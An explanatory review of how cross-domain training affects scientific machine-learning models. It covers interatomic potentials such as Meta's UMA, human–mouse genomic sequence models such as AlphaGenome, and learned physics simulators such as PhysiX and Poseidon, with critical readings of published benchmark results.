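DFT is still slow, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so twice as many atoms take about eight times as long. A machine-learning interatomic potential is a network trained to reproduce DFT results, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. Semafor's *Meta releases new data set* reports Meta's claim that its model UMA gets the same result 10,000 times faster. Speed matters most in simulations, where a program uses the forces to move each atom a tiny distance and then recalculates the forces, often millions of times.

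### Why datasets disagree about the same atoms

A DFT calculation needs a formula, called a functional, for part of the electrons' energy. Nobody knows the exact formula, so researchers choose an approximation that suits their subject. They commonly use PBE for inorganic crystals and ωB97M-V for molecules. DFT programs also measure energy from different zero points. A model trained on pooled datasets therefore gets conflicting labels for the same arrangement of atoms.

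The zero points are fairly easy to correct. In an invented example, one program gives a water molecule an energy of −14.2 electronvolts (eV) and another gives −2,079.5 eV. The energies of the three separate atoms add up to −4.0 eV in the first program and −2,069.4 eV in the second. Subtracting these totals from the molecule's energies leaves −10.2 and −10.1 eV. UMA's developers make this kind of correction and add a standard heat of formation for each atom. *ILMlip* (2026), another model of atoms, learns an energy offset for each element in its largest source of data.

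The remaining disagreement depends on how the atoms are arranged. In *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Kim, You and colleagues (2025) calculated how energy changes as a molecule rotates and as two water molecules move relative to each other. The shapes of the energy curves differed between functionals, so no fixed correction for each element could make them agree.

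Cobalt and nickel are an extreme case. Two widely used crystal datasets add an energy correction when these metals occur together with oxygen. The correction suits metal oxides but is misleading when an oxygen-containing molecule lands on pure cobalt. Kim and colleagues found that most models trained on these datasets badly mispredicted how strongly molecules stick to cobalt and nickel. They could not tell why UMA avoided these errors.

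### How UMA combines five datasets

Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025), in *UMA*, trained a family of models on the following data.

| Type of structure | Number of structures |
|---|---|
| Catalyst surfaces, mostly with molecules on them | 229 million |
| Inorganic materials | 101 million |
| Molecules | 76 million |
| Metal–organic frameworks (porous crystals that can capture gases) | 29 million |
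| Molecular crystals | 25 million |

Later versions use a fuller set of about 100 million molecules, which brings the total to nearly 500 million structures. The user gives UMA the atoms, their total charge, their spin (which reflects unpaired electrons) and a label naming one of the five datasets. The label selects which DFT settings the model imitates, so UMA can correctly predict five different energies for the same atoms.

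The small and medium models, UMA-S and UMA-M, also use a mixture of linear experts. A layer in an ordinary network multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W. UMA has several matrices in place of each W and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ αₖ (Wₖ x)

Each αₖ is a fraction that sets how much expert k contributes, and the fractions add up to 1. A small network calculates them from the elements present, the charge, the spin and the dataset label. Since every expert only multiplies x by a matrix, adding the matrices first gives the same answer:

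y = W* x, where W* = Σ αₖ Wₖ

Here is an invented example with two experts, where α₁ = 0.75, α₂ = 0.25 and x = (1, 2).

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 8) |
| W₂ | (0, 4) | (8, 0) | (8, 8) |
| W* = 0.75 W₁ + 0.25 W₂ | (3, 1) | (2, 3) | (5, 8) |

Mixing the two experts' outputs gives 0.75 × (4, 8) + 0.25 × (8, 8), which is also (5, 8). Using the merged matrix takes one multiplication instead of two, or one instead of 32 in UMA-S.

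The fractions don't depend on the atoms' positions, so they stay the same throughout a simulation and the program merges the matrices only once. Fixed fractions also avoid sudden jumps in energy, which could occur if the model switched experts as atoms moved. UMA-S has 150 million parameters but uses only about 6 million after merging, and it can simulate 1,000 atoms at 16 steps per second on one graphics processor. The drawback is that every atom in a simulation shares the same blend of experts, whatever its element. Experts that transformed their outputs nonlinearly before mixing could not be merged this way.

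### Joint training at two sizes

Wood and colleagues compared models trained on all the datasets with models trained on one dataset each.

| Joint model | Result compared with single-dataset models |
|---|---|
| Small, no experts | Always worse |
| Small, 32 experts | About the same |
| Large (700 million parameters), no experts | Better in most cases |

This result resembles the image experiments, in which tasks that interfered in a small network helped each other in a larger one. It is stronger evidence about science because the datasets are large and cover fields that usually have separate models. Large models trained on a single dataset often overfitted, fitting their training examples so closely that they got worse at predicting forces in new structures, while the large joint model did not. The joint model did worse than its single-dataset counterpart only on forces in molecules, where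 both models' errors were already small.

The large models had the same design and size, so the comparison is closely matched. But it covers only the first stage of training, and 700 million parameters may be too many for one dataset. A smaller specialist, or one that stopped training earlier, might have overfitted less and closed some of the gap.

The result for the small model with experts is harder to interpret, because the specialists had no experts. Once its experts are merged, the joint model does about as much computing as a specialist, but it stores about 25 times as many parameters. Experts can also help when there is no conflict between fields. When Wood and colleagues added eight experts to two network designs and trained them on molecules alone, accuracy improved by about 10% on average. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts Architectures for Machine Learning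 Interatomic Potentials*, used a different design and also found gains from experts on single datasets. A small specialist with its own experts would therefore probably have beaten the joint model on some datasets.

The average also hides differences between fields. Wood and colleagues report detailed results for UMA-S and two small specialists, one for molecules and one for molecular crystals. Across ten sets of test molecules, each scored on energy and forces, the molecular specialist had a lower error than UMA-S on 13 of the 20 measures. Most of the differences were small, but UMA-S's energy error for negatively charged molecules was 40% higher than the specialist's.

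Molecular crystals benefited much more. UMA-S's average error in lattice energy, a measure of how strongly a crystal's molecules hold together, was 2.7 kilojoules per mole, compared with 6.2 for the specialist. UMA-S was also better at ranking a molecule's possible packings by stability. Wood and colleagues attribute the gain to complementary information in the other datasets, such as the one for molecules. That is plausible, since molecular crystals are made of the same kinds of molecules, but the team did not check by removing the datasets one at a time.

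### UMA against published specialists

The next table compares two released versions of UMA with the best published specialist on each measure. UMA-S-1.2 is the small model that Meta added in March 2026. All figures are errors, so lower is better. Energies are in thousandths of an eV (meV), except lattice energy, which is in kilojoules per mole. Forces are in meV per ångström.

| Measure | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 | Best specialist |
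|---|---|---|---|
| Materials: energy per atom | 17.4 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Materials: forces | 54.2 | 50.7 | 46.3 |
| Catalysts: adsorption energy | 47.9 | 31.8 | 149.1 |
| Catalysts: forces | 21.6 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Molecules: forces | 7.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Porous crystals: adsorption energy | 302.5 | 294.1 | 316.0 |
| Porous crystals: forces | 15.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 |
| Molecular crystals: lattice energy | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

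An earlier small version, UMA-S-1.1, has the lowest lattice-energy error, at 2.13. A larger model is therefore not always better, even within the family.

UMA's most impressive result, a 79% lower error in adsorption energy on catalysts, is weak evidence of transfer. Adsorption energy is the change in energy when a molecule attaches to a surface. The specialists predict that change directly from the combined structure. UMA predicts the total energies of the combined structure and the bare surface, then subtracts the energies of the bare surface and the lone molecule from that of the combined structure. Wood and colleagues say the improvement is "not completely unexpected", because total energies may better account for surface atoms that shift when the molecule attaches. UMA also trained on 14 million bare surfaces that earlier catalyst models had not used. A fair test would compare UMA with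 a specialist trained on the same catalyst data to predict total energies.

On a more practical catalyst test, finding the most stable position for a molecule on a surface, UMA-M-1.1 succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the best specialist. The same differences in method and data could also have contributed to this gap.

UMA-S and UMA-M do worse than specialists on forces partly because they derive forces from the slope of the predicted energy, which keeps a simulation from creating or destroying energy. The strongest materials specialist, EquiformerV2, predicts forces separately, which can give low average errors but poor physics. In a test of how fast the atoms in crystals vibrate, its error for the highest frequency was more than 50 times UMA-M-1.1's. UMA-L, the 700-million-parameter model, also predicts forces separately. Its force error on materials, 45.5, is slightly lower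 than the best specialist's, and its force error on catalysts, 12.2, is only slightly higher. But eSEN, a 30-million-parameter specialist that derives forces from energy like UMA-M, was still slightly better than UMA-M-1.1 on materials, with errors of 16.2 for energy and 49.6 for forces.

Molecular energies are missing from the table because the main results in *UMA* appear to mix two units. They list an error of 59.9 meV for UMA-M-1.1 and 1.35 meV for the eSEN molecule specialist, which makes the generalist look 44 times worse. The appendix lists errors per atom for both models, and there the generalist has the lower error, at 0.74 compared with the same 1.35 for eSEN.

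On Matbench Discovery, a popular test of whether a model can identify stable crystals, UMA-M-1.1 scored 0.929 out of 1, just ahead of eSEN's 0.925. Both models, however, were first fine-tuned on crystal data computed with the test's DFT settings. The result shows that a generalist can be a good starting point for a materials model, but not that it can match specialists at this task without further training.

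The March 2026 update also shows a limit of broad data, because training on hundreds of millions of larger structures did not teach the model to handle pairs of atoms accurately. Earlier versions sometimes gave unphysical energies for pairs of atoms as they moved apart. Wood and colleagues trained two versions of UMA-S-1.2 that were identical except that one was also trained on examples of such pairs. Under the molecular settings, the average energy error was 60 meV with those examples and 2,430 meV without them.

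### What other developers have found

Other teams have found that joint training extends a model's range more than it improves the model in its original field. In *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*, Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on inorganic crystals, then continued training it on crystals, molecules and surfaces. They also tested UMA with its materials label.

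| Error | Crystals only | After joint training | UMA-M-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energies of forms of ice (meV) | 145 | 11 | 546 |
| Energies of molecular crystals (kJ/mol) | 19.6 | 15.8 | 78.9 |
| Energies of strained molecules (kcal/mol) | 10.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Adsorption on metals (eV) | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.097 |
| Resistance of crystals to compression (GPa) | 11.5 | 12.5 | 13.6 |

Joint training reduced the error on ice by more than 90%, but predictions of crystals' resistance to compression got slightly worse. The comparison isn't quite matched because the joint model had more training overall, but extra training alone is unlikely to explain such uneven results.

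UMA did best on metal surfaces and very badly on ice, and its results depended heavily on the label. On the metal surfaces, UMA-M-1.1's error rose from 0.097 eV with the materials label to 3.394 eV with the molecules label, but on ice the molecules label reduced its error from 546 to 121 meV. Each label appeared with only one kind of structure during training, so the model probably associates it with that kind of structure as well as with particular settings. A chemist who wants to simulate a molecule reacting on a crystal has to choose one label for both.

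UMA's internal workings fit this explanation. Wood and colleagues found that the experts most active for molecules overlap little with those for the other datasets. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that UMA's internal features vary more between labels than those of a model that shares its weights without experts. The experts that protect small models from interference may therefore also limit how much training on one field improves results in another.

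Kim and colleagues tried to get more transfer by directly linking the different DFT settings used for crystals and molecules. They trained models on both kinds of data, each under its own settings, then tested them on molecules under the crystal settings. A model trained only on crystals did badly, and adding 0.1% of the molecules, recalculated under the crystal settings, wasn't enough to fix this. When the model also trained on the full set of molecules under their original settings, its predictions improved substantially. The model must therefore have learned something from the molecular data that carried over to the crystal settings.

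They then trained a larger model, SevenNet-Omni, on 15 databases, using the same design and settings as one of their earlier models, which was trained only on crystals. On Matbench Discovery's combined score, the broader model barely beat the earlier one, 0.849 to 0.845. It was much better at tasks that combine molecules with solids, such as predicting how molecules stick to metals. Kim and colleagues traced many of the narrower models' errors on such tasks to wrong energies for isolated molecules. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026) describes a similar benefit in a commercial model. An early version gave reasonable results for lithium and sodium under its molecular settings, although its training data for those metals used only other settings.

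A specialist can still outperform a generalist in a single field. *A Graph Neural Network for the Era of Large Atomistic Models* (2025) fine-tuned a generalist on drug-like molecules and compared it with specialists of a similar design. The generalist matched a slightly smaller specialist but did worse than one with about 50% more parameters. It had also trained on those molecules for far less time, which might explain the gap.

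*DPA4* (2026) comes closest to rebutting the case for generalists. Its largest model has 25 million parameters, half as many as UMA-M uses at once. A version trained only on molecules predicted both energies and forces more accurately than UMA-M-1.1, with less than a tenth of the training compute that Meta reported for the original UMA-M. The two models have different designs, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that joint training helps large models. But it shows that a better design can help more than data from four extra fields, at least for someone who only needs to model molecules. The DPA4 team has not yet tried joint training.

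Other developers are building larger models. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generalist model with 11.5 billion parameters, trained on 473 million structures. The paper is mainly about cutting training time from weeks to hours, so it adds little evidence on whether broader training improves accuracy. Wood and colleagues' experiments suggest that more parameters alone may not help much. Adding experts to a 700-million-parameter model brought the total to 5.6 billion parameters but improved the model only marginally. They suspect that half a billion structures were too few to use the extra capacity.

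## Does training on mouse DNA improve predictions for human DNA?

Training on mouse DNA improves predictions for human DNA, but only slightly. In the best-controlled test, adding mouse data improved a network's predictions of human gene activity in nearly every dataset, by a small amount on average. It made almost no difference to predictions of other signals along human DNA. Training on many more species seems to help most when a model has to make predictions for a genome it has no measurements from.

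Almost every cell in the body carries the same DNA, but a liver cell and a neuron use different genes. Proteins called transcription factors control much of this. They attach to short patterns of DNA letters, or bases, and turn genes up or down. Some of the stretches they attach to, called enhancers, lie tens of thousands of bases away from the gene they affect. Laboratories measure several signals along the genome to find out where this happens:

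- Accessibility experiments show where the DNA is open enough for proteins to attach.
- ChIP-seq shows where a particular transcription factor attaches, or where the proteins that DNA wraps around carry a particular chemical mark.
- CAGE counts the RNA copies that a cell makes of its genes, according to where each copy starts.
- RNA-seq measures RNA along the whole length of a gene.

Each experiment produces a track, a series of values along the genome for one kind of cell. A sequence-to-function model takes only the DNA letters as input and predicts the tracks. Researchers can estimate a mutation's effect by comparing the model's predictions for the DNA with and without the mutation.

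### One network for two genomes

Measuring more people gives such a model little new DNA to learn from, because human genomes are nearly identical. Mouse DNA differs much more, since humans and mice have evolved separately for 90 million years and many of their enhancers have changed. But their transcription factors still bind to very similar DNA patterns.

In *Cross-species regulatory sequence activity prediction*, David Kelley trained one network on 5,313 human and 1,643 mouse tracks. The network reads 131,072 bases at a time and predicts each track in windows of 128 bases. Human and mouse DNA pass through the same layers except the last, which is separate for each species and turns the shared features into tracks.

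Kelley compared this network with two others of the same design and settings, one trained only on human data and one only on mouse data. He tested all three on parts of the genomes that he had kept out of training. Many stretches of mouse DNA share an ancestor with a stretch of human DNA, so training on one could inflate the test score on the other. He therefore put related stretches in the same set, either training or test.

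| Signals | Human datasets improved | Mouse datasets improved |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 94% | 98% |
| Accessibility and ChIP-seq | 55% | 96% |

For CAGE, the average correlation between predictions and measurements rose by 0.013 in humans and 0.026 in mice. Mouse predictions may have improved more because there were less than a third as many mouse tracks as human tracks, though Kelley didn't test this. The 55% figure differs significantly from 50%, but the test treats the datasets as independent, and many of them measure similar cells.

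Joint training also slightly improved the identification of disease-causing mutations. Kelley trained a classifier to distinguish 660 mutations known to cause disease from nearby control mutations, using the networks' predictions. The classifier's AUC was 0.810 with human tracks predicted by the human-only network and 0.817 with the same tracks predicted by the joint network. Adding the predicted mouse tracks raised it to 0.821.

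Mouse tracks can also cover conditions that are hard to measure in people. For example, Kelley's data included tracks from mouse livers sampled over 24 hours. Predictions for those tracks helped explain how genetic differences affect gene activity in human livers, even after he accounted for the available human tracks.

### Does the benefit come from the DNA or the measurements?

Mouse data provide both new DNA and new tracks. To separate their effects, Kelley withheld up to half of the human tracks from training and found that predictions for the rest got no worse. The network apparently had more tracks than it needed, so he concluded that the gain depended on the extra DNA. He inferred this by elimination and didn't vary the amount of mouse DNA directly.

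Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining improves prediction of genomic datasets across species*, also found that adding tracks eventually stops helping. They trained a simplified version of Enformer, a successor to Kelley's network, on one track of interest plus between 1 and 1,642 others. Accuracy on the track of interest was highest with 100 to 200 tracks, then levelled off or fell. Further training on that track alone did not fully recover the lost accuracy. However, they trained every network for only ten passes through the data, and those with more tracks might have needed longer.

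New DNA may help most with CAGE because gene activity depends on complicated combinations of patterns, some far from the gene. Kelley found that the joint network made more use than the single-species networks of activating stretches of DNA over 10,000 bases from the gene.

To check how much the two species have in common, Kelley also gave the joint network human DNA and compared its predictions for mouse tissues with the human CAGE measurements. Across three types of tissue or cell, the correlation was 0.73, almost as high as the 0.75 for its human predictions. Much of that correlation comes from recognising genes that are active everywhere. When he subtracted each gene's average activity, to leave only the differences between tissues, the correlation for the mouse predictions fell to 0.40.

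Mouse data made some human predictions worse. Accuracy fell slightly for H3K9me3, a chemical mark that silences repetitive DNA, perhaps because humans and mice have different repeats. ChIP-seq datasets from two human cancer cell lines, K562 and MCF-7, were also unusually common among those with worse predictions. Kelley suggests that these cells have no mouse equivalent, or that their DNA has mutated away from the standard human sequence given to the network. When he repeated the training, predictions got worse for mostly the same datasets, so the harm was not just random variation.

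### Combining signals in AlphaGenome

Later models were also trained on both human and mouse data, but took in longer stretches of DNA. Enformer, introduced in *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), uses DNA up to 100,000 bases away. Borzoi, introduced in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence* (Linder, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), added RNA-seq. *Interpreting the CTCF-mediated sequence grammar of genome folding with AkitaV2* applied Kelley's method to DNA folding.

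Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome reads a million bases and predicts 5,930 human or 1,128 mouse tracks. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that it matched or beat the best available outside model on 25 of 26 tests of predicting what mutations do. For example, its AUC for predicting whether a mutation raises or lowers a gene's activity was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi.

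These results can't show what the mouse data contributed, because Borzoi also trained on mouse data and the two models differ in many other ways. One difference is that in its final stage of training, AlphaGenome learns to reproduce the predictions of several earlier copies of itself on randomly mutated DNA. Without the random mutations, its score for predicting the direction of a change fell by 0.06, which is about the size of its lead over Borzoi.

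The AlphaGenome ablations are more informative about transfer, though they test it between types of signal rather than between species. The researchers sorted the tracks into four groups covering accessibility, gene activity, splicing and chemical marks. They then trained versions in which only one group could adjust the shared layers. The outputs for the other groups still learned to use those layers, so the researchers could score every version on every task.

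The version trained on all the data generally did best, but the gain depended on the task. Accessibility data alone were enough to predict which mutations change accessibility, while predicting mutations' effects on gene activity benefited from the full set. Removing any one group of data usually did little harm, which suggests the groups contain much of the same information. When the researchers added groups one at a time, predictions about mutations improved most with the first gene-activity and accessibility data, and less with each later addition.

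### Where narrower models still win

Splicing is the step in which a cell cuts segments called introns out of an RNA copy and joins the remaining pieces. Mutations that disrupt it often cause disease. Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with specialized splicing models on seven tests, and AlphaGenome scored highest on six. The seventh used a laboratory experiment that measured whether rare mutations disrupt splicing. On that test, the specialized model Pangolin scored 0.54 and AlphaGenome 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of AlphaGenome's leads were just as small, such as 0.66 to 0.64 on one set of disease mutations.

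*GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* (Robson and Ioannidis, 2026) compares models on about 12,000 mutations from ClinVar, a public database that records whether mutations cause disease. Each model's score is the correlation between its predictions and ClinVar's labels, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Type of mutation only | 76.7 |
| Sei | 50.9 |
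| Pangolin | 85.6 |
| AlphaGenome | 93.2 |
| Sei and Pangolin combined | 95.1 |

Sei is narrower than AlphaGenome but still large, with almost 900 million parameters. It predicts 21,907 tracks but reads only about 4,000 bases at a time. Robson and Ioannidis condensed Sei's predictions in the same way as AlphaGenome's, then combined Sei with Pangolin. Their result suggests that developers can sometimes get the benefit of several signals by combining separate models instead of training one model on everything.

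The test favours models that are good at splicing, because it consists mostly of harmless mutations inside introns and harmful ones at splice sites. That is also why predictions based only on the type of mutation score so well. It is a fair test of finding splicing mutations in ClinVar, but it doesn't rank the models on regulation in general.

### Training on more than two species

Many newer models are first trained on DNA alone, usually by filling in missing letters. This requires no laboratory measurements, so developers can include thousands of species. *GENEB* reports that models pretrained on several species did better on average than those pretrained only on human DNA in all five task categories it examined, which mostly used human DNA. The gap was largest for accessibility (0.605 versus 0.509) and smallest for transcription factor binding (0.570 versus 0.542). As with its plant results,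 this comparison is between separately built models.

Robson and Ioannidis found that the amount of DNA in pretraining can matter more than how closely related it is to the target species. A model pretrained on the human genome did better on yeast tasks than a similar model pretrained only on the much smaller yeast genome.

Even so, learning from DNA alone is a poor substitute for learning from measurements. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) explains that the patterns that control genes are sparse, so a model that learns by filling in missing letters trains mostly on background sequence. In Robson and Ioannidis's accessibility test, the 100-million-parameter version of NTv3, a family of models from the company InstaDeep, scored 42.7 after pretraining on DNA and 72.5 after further training that included tracks. Borzoi scored 70.7, and a larger NTv3 had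 the best score of any model, 75.3.

*A foundational model for joint sequence-function multi-species modeling at scale* (Boshar, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes NTv3, a model pretrained on DNA from more than 128,000 species. The team then trained it on 15,889 tracks from humans, mice, fruit flies and six plants, and on maps of genes and other features in 24 species. After fine-tuning on Borzoi's human and mouse data, NTv3 was up to 3% more accurate than Borzoi on most signals but up to 0.5% less accurate on RNA-seq, which the team attributes to a compromise between tasks.

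Boshar and colleagues did not report results for a copy of NTv3 trained without the other species' tracks, so the fly and plant data may not have improved the human predictions at all. They did compare pretrained with random starting weights, and found that pretraining on DNA greatly improved the model's gene mapping but only modestly improved its track predictions. They also found that a version with 8 million parameters was too small for the multi-species stage and got worse on several tracks. *SPACE* (Yang, Zhu and Su, 2025) uses a mixture of experts to handle different species and types of signal in one model.

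*Evolutionary transfer learning enables organism-wide inference of mammalian enhancer landscapes* (Qiu, Daza and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of adding species one step at a time. The team measured DNA accessibility in 3.9 million cell nuclei from mouse embryos and trained networks to predict it. They then found the corresponding stretches of DNA in up to 240 other mammals and gave each the label of its mouse counterpart. The largest training set had 195 times as many sequences as the mouse-only set, but no new measurements.

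Predictions for unseen mouse DNA improved as the researchers added species, then levelled off at about 32 species. The added species mainly helped the networks learn faster and raised their final accuracy only slightly. Some of the copied labels are wrong because an enhancer can lose its function in one species, and these errors may have limited the gain. The result still suggests that Kelley was right that extra DNA is useful by itself, but it also shows that the benefit runs out quickly for a species that already has good data.

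The benefit was much larger for other species. Around a gene that is active in the fetal liver, an earlier network trained only on mouse DNA predicted an average of 1.2 liver enhancers per species across 136 mammals. The network trained on 32 species predicted 4.6, without predicting more enhancers for other cell types. Qiu and colleagues also checked this network's predictions against measurements from human fetuses, although it had been trained without any human measurements. In human liver cells, DNA that it predicted to be a liver enhancer only in humans was 8.8 times as accessible as DNA that it predicted to be one only in mice.

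How closely related the species need to be depends on whether the model can adapt to the target species. *Improving spliced alignment by modeling splice sites with deep learning* reports that a network trained on mice found human splice sites almost as well as one trained on humans, but accuracy dropped quickly with networks trained on more distant species. Those networks were not fine-tuned on human data. Huang and colleagues instead pretrained on human tracks and fine-tuned on each target species. Compared with training from scratch for the same ten passes, this raised the correlation for a chemical mark common near active genes by 17% in mice, 28% in macaques and, despite their greater distance from humans, 46% in chickens.

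## Does training across physical systems improve each simulation or forecast?

Training across physical systems often improves a learned simulator, but not for every system or forecast length. The benefit can be very large when developers fine-tune a broadly trained model on a system with few examples. In weather forecasting, adding some datasets improved predictions, but using every dataset the developers had collected often made them worse.

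### How one system could help with another

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates how a quantity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. PDEs describe weather, sound, chemical reactions and exploding stars. Computers usually solve them by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps, which can take months on a supercomputer. A learned simulator is a network trained on the results. It takes the state of the grid at one moment and predicts the next state:

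next state = f(current state)

To predict further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the new current state. Errors build up, so a model that is accurate one step ahead may be useless after fifty steps.

Many physical systems share two processes. Transport carries a substance along with a flow, and diffusion spreads it out. Here is an invented example with dye in a row of five grid cells.

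| | Dye in each cell |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 |
| After transport by one cell | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 |
| After diffusion | 0, 0, 2, 4, 2 |

In the diffusion step, each cell passes a quarter of its dye to each neighbour. Smoke in air and salt in seawater follow both rules, so a network that learns them from one system could reuse them for the other.

Some physical systems require a model to learn different features. In a stiff system, some changes happen much faster than others. For example, a chemical reaction may finish almost instantly in air that drifts for hours, and features that track the drift may miss the reaction. In a confined system, such as sound in a maze, the walls determine most of what happens, so a small error in a wall's position can spoil the whole prediction. Turbulent flow has swirls of many sizes and may have no walls. A small model may lack the capacity to learn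 all these features well.

### One model for many simulations

In *The Well*, Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) assembled 15 terabytes of simulations in 16 datasets, covering subjects from polymer solutions to merging neutron stars. They trained four standard network designs on individual datasets, for up to 12 hours each on one graphics processor. They scaled the errors so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average value everywhere.

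Nguyen, Koneru and Grover (*PhysiX*, 2025) trained one 4.5-billion-parameter model on eight of these datasets. PhysiX treats a simulation as a video. It converts the frames into tokens, predicts the next tokens and converts those back into frames. A small separate network for each dataset then reduces errors in the frames. For comparison, the team trained models of the same design and size, with the same settings, on one dataset each. The table lists the single-dataset model's error first, then the joint model's.

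| System | 1 step ahead | 2–8 steps | 27–56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid layers sliding past each other | 0.069 → 0.070 | 0.236 → 0.118 | 0.452 → 0.397 |
| Convection in a heated layer | 0.137 → 0.147 | 0.436 → 1.090 | 0.724 → 0.646 |
| Hot and cold gas mixing | 0.359 → 0.343 | 0.565 → 0.357 | 1.014 → 0.998 |
| Self-propelled particles in a fluid | 0.150 → 0.090 | 0.844 → 0.477 | 1.352 → 1.381 |
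| Reacting chemicals | 0.042 → 0.021 | 1.487 → 0.038 | 62.484 → 0.895 |
| Polymer solution | 0.251 → 0.237 | 0.764 → 0.406 | not reported |

Including the results for 9–26 steps, the joint model had the lower error in 16 of 22 comparisons. Joint training did the clearest harm on convection, where it more than doubled the error over steps 2–8. The scoring may partly explain this. Each long test begins at the start of a simulation, when the fluid is probably barely moving, so even small errors are large relative to the variation in the fluid.

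The biggest gain, for reacting chemicals, is mostly due to the single-dataset model failing completely. The size of this gain is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give the joint model an error of 12.6 over steps 27–56, not 0.9. A smaller specialist might have done better, since 4.5 billion parameters is a lot to train on one dataset. For the mixing gases, one of the standard networks had a one-step error of 0.196, well below both figures in the table.

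The matched comparison leaves out two sets of sound simulations, one in a maze and one above a staircase-shaped surface. These confined systems seem most likely to conflict with turbulent flows, and PhysiX did worst on them against the standard networks, with a one-step error 6 times the best network's in the maze and 39 times above the staircase. Without matched specialists, we can't tell whether joint training was responsible. Nguyen and colleagues point out that converting frames to tokens introduces rounding errors, which do more damage in datasets with little variation.

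PhysiX's advantage over the standard networks is also less certain because published errors for those networks differ. For sliding fluid layers, the PhysiX paper reports an error of 0.070, which is 91% lower than the 0.808 it gives for the best standard network. But it also mentions that The Well's developers had reported problems reproducing their baselines. The table from Ohana and colleagues gives a best error of 0.103 for the same system, which would make the reduction 32%. For self-propelled particles, PhysiX narrowly beats the baselines in its own paper, but its error of 0.090 is well above the best error of 0.047 in Ohana and colleagues' table.

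PhysiX also tests whether broader training helps, because it started from the weights of a model trained on ordinary video. Starting from these weights gave lower error than starting from random ones in 23 of 29 comparisons. Two of those 23 are doubtful, because the figures for reacting chemicals exactly repeat those for self-propelled particles. For sliding fluid layers, starting from the video model's weights made every prediction beyond the first step worse.

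### Gains before and after fine-tuning

A simple way to express transfer is to divide the broadly trained model's error by the narrower model's error, so that a ratio below 1 means that breadth helped. For self-propelled particles one step ahead, PhysiX's ratio without any fine-tuning is

0.090 / 0.150 = 0.60

which is a 40% lower error. Both models had trained on self-propelled particles, so the ratio measures what the other seven datasets added.

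The PhysiX team also tried two systems that were not in the joint training data. They fine-tuned two versions of the model on each, one that had already trained on the eight physics datasets and one that came straight from video. For a gas with colliding shock waves, the ratio over steps 9–26 is

0.358 / 0.366 = 0.98

or a 2% lower error. This ratio measures how much the earlier physics training still helped after both versions had learned from the new system's own data. The two ratios come from different systems, so they can't show that fine-tuning erased a gain. They do show why a large gain from joint training is poor evidence that the model will be a much better starting point for something new.

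Earlier physics training lowered the error by 0–8% across both new systems and all ranges. The benefit could be larger, because both versions apparently used a token converter that had already been trained on physics. The team did not measure whether physics training reduced the number of examples needed for fine-tuning.

### How much data can pretraining save?

In *POSEIDON*, Herde, Raonić and colleagues measured how much pretraining reduces the number of examples a new task needs. They pretrained a model on six sets of fluid simulations, which follow two basic equations, then fine-tuned it on 15 new tasks, nine of which involved partial differential equations (PDEs) that were not in the pretraining data. On the median task, Poseidon needed only about 20 examples to match a Fourier neural operator, a widely used network for PDEs, trained on 1,024.

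That comparison combines the benefits of pretraining and of a newer design. Comparing Poseidon with the same design trained from scratch helps separate them. The table shows roughly how many examples each model needed to reach the same accuracy, calculated from the paper's efficiency scores.

| Task | Fourier neural operator | Poseidon's design, from scratch | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow from new starting patterns | 1,024 | 190 | 1 |
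| Waves in a layered material | 1,024 | 79 | 22 |
| Separation of a material into phases | 1,024 | 158 | 60 |
| Steady diffusion | 4,096 | 418 | 96 |
| Steady waves | 4,096 | 68 | 52 |

The first task uses an equation from pretraining, and the other four do not. Pretraining reduced the data needed on all five tasks, but on the four with unfamiliar equations it did so by a factor of only 1.3 to 4.4, far less than the reduction relative to the Fourier network. On steady waves, the version trained from scratch was more accurate than the pretrained one when both had 512 examples.

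The version trained from scratch is also about 30 times smaller than the Poseidon model in the table. But the smallest Poseidon model, which is about the same size as the version trained from scratch, still clearly beat the networks trained from scratch, so pretraining must account for a good part of the benefit.

The same pretraining data helped much less when Herde and colleagues used it on a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small patches of the grid. On six of the 15 tasks, the pretrained network needed fewer examples than a convolutional network trained from scratch, but it needed more on eight, including the waves and the separating material. Whether fluid simulations help with wave equations therefore depends on the network as well as the physics.

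Another experiment tested the effect of variety in the pretraining data separately from the amount. Two versions of Poseidon trained on the same number of simulations, one using half the simulations from all six sets and the other using all the simulations from three sets. The version trained on three sets did worse on 10 of the 15 tasks and about the same on four. This is good evidence that variety is useful in itself, at least among fluid flows.

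It is less obvious why pretraining on fluid flows would help with steady diffusion, which has no movement, shock waves or turbulence. After one fine-tuning example, Poseidon returned something close to its input, and after 16, it had begun to smooth the input. It still learned the task well when the researchers froze the main part of the network and adjusted only the layers that convert inputs and outputs. Pretraining had evidently taught the network features that were useful beyond fluids.

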